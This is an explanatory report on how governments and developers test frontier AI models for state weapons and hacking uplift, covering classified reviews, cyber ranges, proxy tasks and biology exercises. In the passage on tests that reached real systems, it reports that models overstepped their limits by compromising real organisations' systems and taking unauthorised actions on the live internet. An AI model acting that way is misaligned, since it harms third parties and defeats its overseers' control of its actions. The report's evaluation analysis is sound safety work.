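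The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order signed on 2 June, before the pause, calls for a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities. It puts a different agency in charge of deciding which American models need government review. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government secrets, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

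Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they offer it to other trusted partners, such as power grid operators. That is longer than the three working days the UK institute had with Claude Opus 4.6. But participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using this process as a licensing system. It also doesn't cover biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service points out that gaps could arise if developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short.

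The administration finished the details of its voluntary AI safety tests in August but did not immediately explain what it would measure or how it would report results, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). Defense One (2026) noted that month that officials' public comments did not establish whether companies had begun to hand over models. The framework was still not public as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026) describes a lawsuit over the framework.

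Open-weight models appear to fall outside the review. In *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) cite three unnamed people who knew the policy. The review therefore seems to leave out the models that a foreign program can use most freely.

The exemption is partly defensible because a government needs nobody's permission to test a model that anyone can download. American agencies could copy Kimi K3 onto a classified network, retrain it on secret data and study it for a year, which would come much closer to what a foreign state can do than a 30-day review. But the results would arrive too late to affect the release. It is also unknown whether any agency is doing this.

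### Why clearance adds more in some fields

Classified knowledge is most useful when it comes from recent experience. The United States has plenty of recent experience with nuclear weapons and hacking, but much less with biological and chemical weapons.

| Field | American experience | Known federal testing |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Current: laboratories maintain warheads and work on new designs | NNSA leads |
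| Cyber | Current: military and intelligence agencies hack foreign networks | NSA runs the classified benchmark; CAISI leads unclassified tests |
| Chemical | Past: the country finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2023 | CAISI leads unclassified tests; the Energy Department helps coordinate |
| Biological | Past: the offensive program ended in 1969, and defensive research continues | CAISI leads unclassified tests; the Energy Department helps coordinate |

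A team with security clearance can test a model's hacking ability on real problems. If an agency knows of an unpublished software flaw, it can give the model the affected program and see whether the model finds the flaw. The answer can't have been in the training data, and the agency may know how long its own specialists took to find it. The agency could therefore estimate how much labour the model would save at least one leading state, which an outside test team can't do.

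NNSA could make a similar comparison for nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy is exploring AI for designing, manufacturing and maintaining warheads, and expects it might drastically cut the time needed to field a new weapon. By comparing projects that used AI with similar ones that didn't, NNSA could measure how much AI helps an established nuclear program. That would be much better evidence than a survey of experts. If any agency has made such a comparison, it has not published the result.

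Biology is harder because President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive program in 1969. A scientist who was 25 that year would now be 82. The program's records survive, but staff at the Stepnogorsk plant also had detailed protocols and still needed years of help from people who had done the work. The American program also predates modern genetic engineering, so evaluators can't use its records to determine whether a newly designed agent would work.

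Cleared biologists have access to intelligence and defensive research, and they know more about foreign programs than Anthropic does. But they would have to judge many of a model's suggestions much as outside virologists do, from general knowledge and experiments on harmless organisms. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists a biology red-teaming exercise with CAISI, so government testing in this field exists, but the listing doesn't show that the exercise drew on weapons experience.

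Security clearance adds most to nuclear testing, although developers worry most about biology. A model can probably give only limited help to a nuclear program, because fissile material is hard to produce. Hacking is the only area where cleared testers have recent experience and the risk from AI is large and growing.

### Budgets and blind spots

Evaluators still have limited resources when they test in classified settings. CAISI's annual budget is $10 million, which is also the upper limit RAND gives for a single operation in its fourth tier. A foreign program could therefore spend as much on one target as CAISI can spend on all its evaluations in a year.

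NNSA also has limited means. It asked the Technology Modernization Fund for help partly because its limited computing infrastructure prevented it from evaluating models quickly. The fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* describes a $28.4 million award that began in December 2025. The money also covers projects on wildfire mapping and radiological emergencies, and it isn't NNSA's whole budget for testing AI. Still, the request suggests that even the agency with the best nuclear expertise was short of basic equipment for testing models.

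American experts also know American methods best, and more money wouldn't change that. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been enriching uranium with an electromagnetic technique that the United States had abandoned in the 1940s. Western intelligence agencies had largely missed it. An American team testing a model in 1990 might have dismissed its help with that technique as obsolete, even though Iraq was pursuing it.

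Intelligence can correct such assumptions only if it is accurate, and it may mislead testers into preparing for a program that doesn't exist or has changed direction. A cleared team should therefore test some routes that its own country would never choose, though this leaves less time for more likely ones.

A national laboratory could also make a more realistic positive control than a developer can, by training a model on restricted data and asking colleagues without access to that data to find out what the model can do. But the laboratory would have to guard the trained model as a weapons secret.

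### Results that outsiders cannot check

Some secrecy is unavoidable. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a detailed hacking benchmark could help criminals evaluate and improve their own systems. But secrecy also prevents customers, researchers and smaller developers from checking whether the government applies its rules consistently.

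The executive order adds to the problem by giving the NSA's director a role in setting the threshold and the final decision on which models cross it. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that outside experts have no way to catch errors. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's security centre and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and technical staff and don't depend on money from AI developers.

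This would be an improvement, because a second cleared team could repeat a test and disagree with the first. But the centres still wouldn't be fully independent. The Defense Department pays for much of their work, so they might hesitate to criticise the agencies that sponsor them.

Publishing the test conditions would also help and need not reveal any secrets. Outsiders would still have to trust the verdict, but they would know whether it came from a three-day check or a six-month study.

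### Governments that test models and also use them

The agencies that test frontier models also want to use them. NNSA hopes to speed up its weapons work, and the NSA conducts espionage. According to Defense One, a June national security directive required intelligence and defence agencies to give their staff access to the most advanced models without delay. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* criticises the early, privileged access that the order gives the government.

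People who use a model every day learn what it can do, so a hacking unit may be much better at elicitation than a small test team. But an agency that both uses and tests a model has conflicts of interest. It may be reluctant to call the model dangerous if that would delay its access, and it might keep quiet about an ability it wants to use against other countries. No public evidence shows that an agency has distorted a test for these reasons, but the results are secret, so outsiders probably wouldn't find out if one had.

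The companies also have a financial interest. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A developer with a government contract may find it difficult to refuse that government's request for access or to dispute its findings.

Anthropic refused a request and sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for weapons that operate without human involvement or for mass surveillance of Americans. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported on 6 March 2026 that President Trump had responded by telling federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out, and that the defence secretary had labelled the company a supply chain risk. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's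 technology, but did not make clear whether the nuclear testing would continue.

The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, but it put at risk one of the few arrangements for finding out whether Claude could help a foreign weapons program. NNSA needed a year of red teaming before it could share its list of warning signs, and a new agency or team would probably need much of that time too.

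The break was only partial, and by August, according to Rozen, the White House was inviting Anthropic to discuss the new cyber tests. But a break can cut a developer off from cleared testers, and the testers off from its models, even when neither side has changed its view of the risk.

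## Cyber ranges, substitute tasks and other stand-ins

Even a test team with security clearances and full access to a model can't release a disease or break into a foreign ministry to see whether the model helps. It has to use proxy tasks, which are safe or legal substitutes for dangerous ones. Breaking into an invented company's network stands in for attacking a real company, and planning a defence against a crop disease stands in for planning to spread one.

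### When a proxy task is good evidence

A proxy task has to meet two conditions before its result is good evidence about a state program:

- Tracking: success on the proxy task must track success on the real one. A model that does better on the proxy should also do better at the real thing.
- Resources: whatever the test leaves out, such as a laboratory or secret data, must not change what the model contributes.

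Testers can rarely check directly whether a substitute task tracks the real one, because nobody may carry out the real task. They can compare a written test with harmless laboratory work, and the results so far are discouraging. By spring 2025, leading models outscored expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, but models from about the same time made no significant difference to the success of the 153 novices in the laboratory trial.

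The resource condition holds if uplift is about the same with the test team's resources as with the state's. It can fail in either direction, as these invented numbers show:

| Resources | Success without the model | Success with the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists only | 2% | 4% | 2 points |
| Scientists and a laboratory | 30% | 55% | 25 points |
| Scientists, a laboratory and veteran weapons staff | 80% | 84% | 4 points |

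A test without a laboratory would miss most of the model's value to the program in the second row, because people need a laboratory to act on the model's advice. A test with a laboratory but no veterans would greatly overstate the model's value to the program in the third row, whose veterans already know most of what the model could tell them. For that program, a test with scientists alone would give 2 points, close to the correct 4, but only because the large errors from leaving out the laboratory and the veterans nearly cancel.

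Anyone applying the resource condition must first decide which actor the test is about, and Zhang's six attributes are one way to do that.

### The Zero Energy range

Cyber ranges are the most realistic proxies in regular use. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, which simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The designers of AISI's earlier ranges planted a weak route for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the new range has stronger security and no planted route, so a model has to find its own.

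Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
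| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that the model is reliable on this network, although a model with a true success rate of 78% would still achieve them about one time in twenty. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that this compares building a test with passing it. A useful comparison would be between the model and human attackers on the same network.

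Besides applying known techniques, both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. They are therefore less likely to have succeeded by recalling a published solution.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. It had also switched off internet access. A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. The models had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold, so the test shows much more about moving through a network than about breaking into one from outside.

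OpenAI gives its highest cyber rating, "Critical", to a model that meets either of two criteria. The first is that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical, and AISI thinks its results support the rating, particularly on the second criterion.

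That seems right, though a network with no one guarding it may not count as fully hardened. The range is much weaker evidence about flaws in many real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a more direct test of those, a set of 226 challenges built on real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, about two and a half times as many as the 34 GPT-5.6 Sol solved, but still failed more than 60%. On Zero Energy, the success rate went from zero for the older model to 100% for the newer one. A range that scores only complete success can make a large improvement look like a sudden leap.

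A leading hacking agency could presumably already break into a company like this one, so for such an agency the model changes the price of a break-in. The $10 million that RAND allows for one standard state operation would pay for about 60,000 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, although most real operations also require things that a run on a range does not.

### What a cyber range leaves out

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. Attacks by humans provide some evidence of how much such staff matter. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* describes authorised attacks by a team from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. At one organisation, the defenders isolated all three computers that the team had compromised, each within 20 minutes, and forced the team to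 abandon its plan. The exercise then resumed on the assumption that the attackers were already inside, and the team found other routes to privileged systems.

So active defenders may stop an attack early and still have a network that is easy to cross once someone is in. Zero Energy began at about the point where the American exercise resumed, skipping the stage where defenders had done best. A real attacker would have had to get through that stage first.

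Ranges also don't reproduce the length of real operations. American agencies said in 2024 that the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon had kept its access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to survive software updates, staff changes and occasional searches for intruders, and may do nothing for months. Crossing a network in 15 hours does not show whether a model could do this. Zero Energy did not measure whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access.

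The simulated company had no cloud systems or real employees, and its network was smaller than most corporate ones. Thesis9 notes that these simplifications make an attack harder in some ways and easier in others, since a small network has fewer ways in but also less to search. However, a model can't send deceptive messages when there are no employees to receive them, and a spy agency couldn't use its knowledge of an organisation when the network doesn't belong to a real one.

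Zero Energy is a good proxy for the part of an attack between the first foothold and control of the network. It is a worse proxy for a state's resources. A state might already have a stolen password or an employee inside the target who works for it, which would make the model's skill at finding a route through the network less useful against that target. The state might gain more from using the model on hundreds of targets where it has no such help.

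Evaluators can lawfully get a more realistic target by testing models on a real system with its owner's consent. AISI used a staging version of its own research platform, a copy used to try out changes. Over two weeks, its engineers and security staff used several leading models to look for configuration errors and found a previously unknown one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. This is closer to real conditions than a range, because nobody designed the platform as a test. But the staff were working with the models to defend the platform, and a research institute's platform may have little in common with a power grid.

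### Tests that reached real systems

Test teams can't safely make ranges more realistic just by connecting them to the internet. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests over the summer of 2026. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

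After OpenAI disclosed that its models had got into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that three of its models had compromised systems at three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The exercises were ordinary security puzzles run with Irregular, but the test environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

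Anthropic later put the total at four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access. A second, larger search, in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million flagged transcripts, found no other cases as serious.

In its own tests, AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI models acted against real people and organisations during AISI's tests.

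These incidents are the main reason to isolate a range completely, as AISI did with Zero Energy. A test that accidentally attacks a hospital or a software company causes the harm it was supposed to help prevent. But isolation removes resources that every real attacker has. A model without the internet can't look up a product's documentation, download a new tool or read about the people who run the network. A test team could copy some of this material onto the range beforehand, but it would have to guess what the model will need.

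The incidents are also some of the only public evidence on whether skills models show in exercises carry over to real systems. The skills evidently do carry over, at least against systems with basic weaknesses. The incidents are poor evidence about well-defended government networks, because weak systems are the ones a model is most likely to get into by accident.

### The 16-hour biology exercise

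Anthropic ran its crop-disease exercise for Mythos 5.1 with the consultancy Frontier Design Group. Two of the five teams had a plant disease specialist, and the other three had a general microbiologist. The exercise tested whether the model could make up for the microbiologists' lack of specialist knowledge. Independent experts graded the teams' plans.

The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure and got the highest innovation score. Specialists still noticed things the model missed, such as a conflict between several resistance genes that act on connected pathways. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model.

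Anthropic and the consultancy concluded that the generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise, but a result from five teams is suggestive at most. The ranking was different in the earlier version of the exercise, with Mythos 5, when two of the three generalist teams beat every specialist team. One unusually good microbiologist could account for much of either result.

Performance on the exercise may not predict performance on weapons work. Protecting a crop and attacking one both involve reading the literature, choosing an approach and planning experiments. But scientists publish far more about protecting crops than about destroying them, so a model may be better at the peaceful task. The graders also judged written plans that nobody had tested on plants.

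The exercise meets the resource condition even less well. A state's laboratory would probably make the model more useful than it was in the exercise, but its specialists would make the model less useful, because the exercise measured how well the model replaces a specialist and the state may already have one. The result therefore applies better to a moderately resourced program that is short of specialists than to a large one with plenty.

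### The RNA design task

In Anthropic's RNA task, people and models receive a set of RNA sequences with a score for each, but are not told what the scores measure. They have to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score as high as possible. Since 2018, the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics has given the task to 57 people drawn from the best American candidates who combine biology with machine learning.

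Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts. On average, its best designs beat those of at least 75% of the human participants, and its predictions beat those of at least 90%. In one attempt, its predictions were better than the top participant's. Dyno has never published the sequences, so the model can't have learned the answers in training.

People were supposed to spend no more than two or three hours on the task, while the model had two hours of tool use, a powerful processor and one million tokens. Outside reviewers of the system card estimated that the people had two to ten times as many resources as the model. A million tokens cost about $50 at list price, while two to three hours of a specialist's time cost $300 to $750 at $150 to $250 an hour. The reviewers worried that Anthropic had underestimated the model and asked the company to raise the model's budget or show how the score changes as the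 budget grows.

The reviewers are right to ask for results at several budgets, even though cost is an odd way to compare a person with a model, because $50 might buy more work from one than from the other. The model's score is only a lower bound, and a government wouldn't stop at $50. Their objection matters less to Anthropic's conclusion about the model, since the company already accepts that the model matches the best people on this task and treats the task as necessary but insufficient evidence of dangerous ability.

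Anthropic ran a second version with more resources, giving the model 24 hours of tool use, two million tokens and eight graded reports from earlier attempts by an older model, Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. Earlier models had also improved on most measures, but not on predictions across all the sequences.

The graded reports are a rough stand-in for a laboratory. In a laboratory, scientists would make the designs, measure them and learn which ones worked, and the reports gave the model similar information about its earlier attempts. If such feedback improves the model's work, a test without it understates what the model would contribute to a program with a laboratory, and the ordinary version of the task fails the resource condition. But Anthropic also increased the time and the number of tokens, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from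 the feedback.

The task is also only weakly linked to weapons. Designing sequences is an early step in many kinds of biological work, most of them harmless, and a model that does it very well could still be no help with any of the later steps.

Another of Anthropic's biology tests is meant to measure whether a model can design DNA fragments that would get past the safety screening at companies that make DNA to order, but its results do not track that ability. Anthropic plans to drop the test because the automatic grading can pass designs that would not work biologically and reject some that might. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten viruses, but this result is not reassuring because the criteria are unreliable.

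### The Nth Country Experiment and Project Bacchus

Long before they had AI models to test, governments used proxy tasks to study what small groups could do. In 1964, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked three young physicists to design a nuclear weapon, to learn how easily one more country, the "Nth", could do so. The physicists had recently finished their doctorates, had no experience of weapons work and could use only public information.

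When the physicists wanted to run an experiment, they described it on paper, and the laboratory's weapons specialists told them what the result would have been. The physicists had put in about three person-years of work by the time the project ended in 1967, and had produced a design the laboratory considered credible.

The experiment tracked the design step well, because the graders had built nuclear weapons and could judge whether the design would work. It did not show that three physicists could make a bomb, because they had no fissile material and built and tested nothing. The answers to their imaginary experiments may also have been more reliable than the results of a new program's early tests.

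Project Bacchus, by contrast, used real equipment and needed no new design. In 1999 and 2000, the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency had a small team set up a plant in the Nevada desert with ordinary commercial equipment, to see whether the team could produce germs without anyone noticing. The project reportedly cost about $1.6 million, and the team's purchases raised no alarm. The plant made about a kilogram of a harmless relative of the anthrax bacterium. The New York Times disclosed the project in September 2001.

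The Nevada team's work was good evidence that a small plant can escape notice, but weaker evidence that a small group can make a biological weapon. The team did not have to obtain a dangerous strain, protect itself from infection or turn the product into a working weapon, a step that took the Stepnogorsk plant five years. It also had government backing, so nobody would have gone to prison if someone had reported its purchases to the police. People who face no such risk may take fewer precautions and work faster.

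Neither project had a comparison group, so neither could have measured uplift even if AI had existed. Their length still makes them useful models for AI testing. Five biologists working for 16 hours each put in 80 hours, while three person-years come to about 6,000 hours, or 75 times as many. A modern version could have two groups of young scientists work on a harmless but difficult project for a year, one with a leading model and one without. Repeating the Livermore experiment would be worse because it would teach more people to design nuclear weapons.

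### Supplying the steps a state can already do

Test teams can make a proxy more like a state program by giving the model, or the people using it, the results of work that a state could do without help. Suppose a project has five steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time, independently of the others, so it completes the whole project only 8% of the time. If a state can reliably do three of the steps on its own, it needs the model only for the other two, and the model gets both right 36% of the time. A test of all five steps would make the model look much less useful to that state than it is.

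The Livermore specialists did this when they answered the physicists' questions about experiments. AISI did it by accident when it gave the Astra models a partial foothold, and it plans to do it on purpose in the next version of Zero Energy, which will have one starting point outside the network and one inside. The difference between the scores will directly measure how much a foothold, a resource that states often have, adds to what the model achieves.

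In a similar comparison in biology, Anthropic asked models to predict whether modified versions of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble correctly. It ran the task under three conditions: with no specialist software, with an existing AI model trained on proteins, and with public data the models could use to train their own protein model. A team with security clearances could run a task the same way and add restricted data as a fourth condition.

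Simulators can stand in for physical equipment. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes tests in which models wrote flight software for a simulated drone and revised it after each simulated flight. The simulator provided the aircraft, the test range and the data an engineer would collect. Claude Opus 5 hit its target in 80% of launches in the easiest setting but in only 20% across all nine. Anthropic warns that nothing substitutes for testing real hardware, but it expects progress in the simulator to carry over to real engineering, partly because it has seen people use its models successfully for similar work.

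A test team has to know what a state can already do before it can choose which steps to supply, and that information is often secret. If the team supplies too much, it will overstate the model's value to a weaker program. Results supplied on paper are also easier to interpret than real ones. A technician whose experiment fails may not know whether the idea was wrong or someone contaminated a sample, and the program may most need help with working that out.

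### Measuring at several budgets

A test team that can't match a state's budget can run the same test at several smaller budgets and extrapolate from the results. This works best for computing power, since each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate on AISI's hacking tasks by a roughly constant amount.

Extrapolating from small budgets is useful but risky. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Fifty million is about 4.6 doublings of 2 million, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. If the trend continued, the success rate would be about 53% with a billion tokens and 89% with 100 billion. With a trillion, it would be an impossible 107%, so the trend must flatten at some point, but results from small budgets alone don't show where.

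The prediction for a billion tokens, 20 times the largest measured budget, is still useful because officials can see from it that a system scoring 30% may be much more capable than it appears. A cautious team would publish the prediction with a wide range, then pay for one expensive run to check whether the trend holds.

Evaluators cannot extrapolate when every score is zero, because there is no trend to extend. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, though AISI acknowledges that more time, more tokens or different prompts might have changed that. A test team can partly solve this problem by scoring the stages of an attack separately. Progress is then visible if a model gets halfway through the attack at one budget and two-thirds of the way at a larger one.

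Testers could apply the same method to people. Running an exercise for 16, 80 and 400 hours would show whether the model's help grows as a team gets to know a problem, or shrinks as the team learns to manage without it. This would cost much more than computer runs but far less than a state program. Testers should change only one thing at a time; the second version of the RNA task changed more than one.

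Extrapolation is useful for resources that a team can increase gradually, such as computing power, working hours and perhaps the number of people. It can't substitute for access to a secret design or permission to attack a foreign network, because a team either has these or doesn't, and running more tests without them produces no trend to extrapolate.

### Using AI agents as staff

Test teams can also use AI agents in place of the hundreds of people they can't hire. An agent is a model that works through a task on its own with software tools, and a team can run many copies at once. Of the ways to extend a proxy task, this one narrows the gap in labour the most and the gaps in secret data and laboratories the least.

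Short tests are already affordable. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost about $11 an hour. At that rate, running 1,000 agents would cost about $440,000 for a 40-hour week and about $22 million for a 2,000-hour working year. The US testing centre, which has $10 million a year, could pay for several such weeks but not the full year, while a leading developer could pay for the year.

AI agents are strongest at computer work that used to occupy many trained people. In one of Anthropic's tests of intelligence analysis, models had to identify which of several social media accounts belonged to the same person. A typical case contained about 37,000 words, which would take a human analyst about two and a half hours to read. Claude Mythos Preview read a case and wrote a full assessment in about 11 minutes. A test team can therefore use such a model to stand in for a large group of analysts.

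The accounts in the test were invented, though, and Anthropic says the text was not fully realistic. A state's intelligence service has real messages, travel records and purchased data, often more than its staff have time to read. Anthropic expects models to help well-resourced actors make fuller use of the data they already hold. A test team can imitate the analysts' work but lacks the state's files, so it may underestimate how much a state would gain from replacing its analysts with models.

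A thousand agents also differ from a thousand engineers because copies of one model tend to fail in the same places, while engineers have varied training and experience of what went wrong on earlier projects. The repeated-attempts formula will therefore exaggerate what a large group of copies can do. Evaluators could reduce the problem by mixing models from several developers, but these models have learned from much of the same public material.

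Laboratory work limits agents more severely, because a laboratory could run only a few of the experiments that 1,000 agents proposed. Agents could usefully choose the most promising ones, but they could not make cells grow faster. The same limit applies to weapons hardware. Anthropic expects access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint even when models write the software.

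| What a state has | Supplying finished steps | Several budgets | AI agents as staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many skilled workers | Helps somewhat | Helps somewhat | Closes much of the gap for computer work |
| Computing power | Little help | Closes much of the gap | Little help |
| Secret data | Helps only if a government provides the data | No help | Almost no help |
| Laboratories and test sites | Helps somewhat, through recorded or simulated results | Little help | Little help |
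| Years of hidden access | Helps somewhat, by starting inside the network | Little help | Little help |

Agents also make uplift harder to measure. A test with 1,000 agents shows what a small group could do with a large artificial staff. A state would add the agents to its existing staff, and may gain much less from them if it was never short of people. Test teams can better approximate a state's gain by running the same project twice, first with agents built on the new model and then with agents built on the best open-weight model, which every state can already use. The difference in results would estimate how much the new model adds to a large workforce that already has good AI.

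That comparison would be most convincing in hacking, where both groups of agents could attack the same isolated network and software could score the results. In biology, both groups would write plans, and experts would have to guess which would work. A test team could rent an automated laboratory and let the agents try their ideas on harmless organisms. But its own staff would still have chosen the problems, without the records that might show where a real program is stuck.
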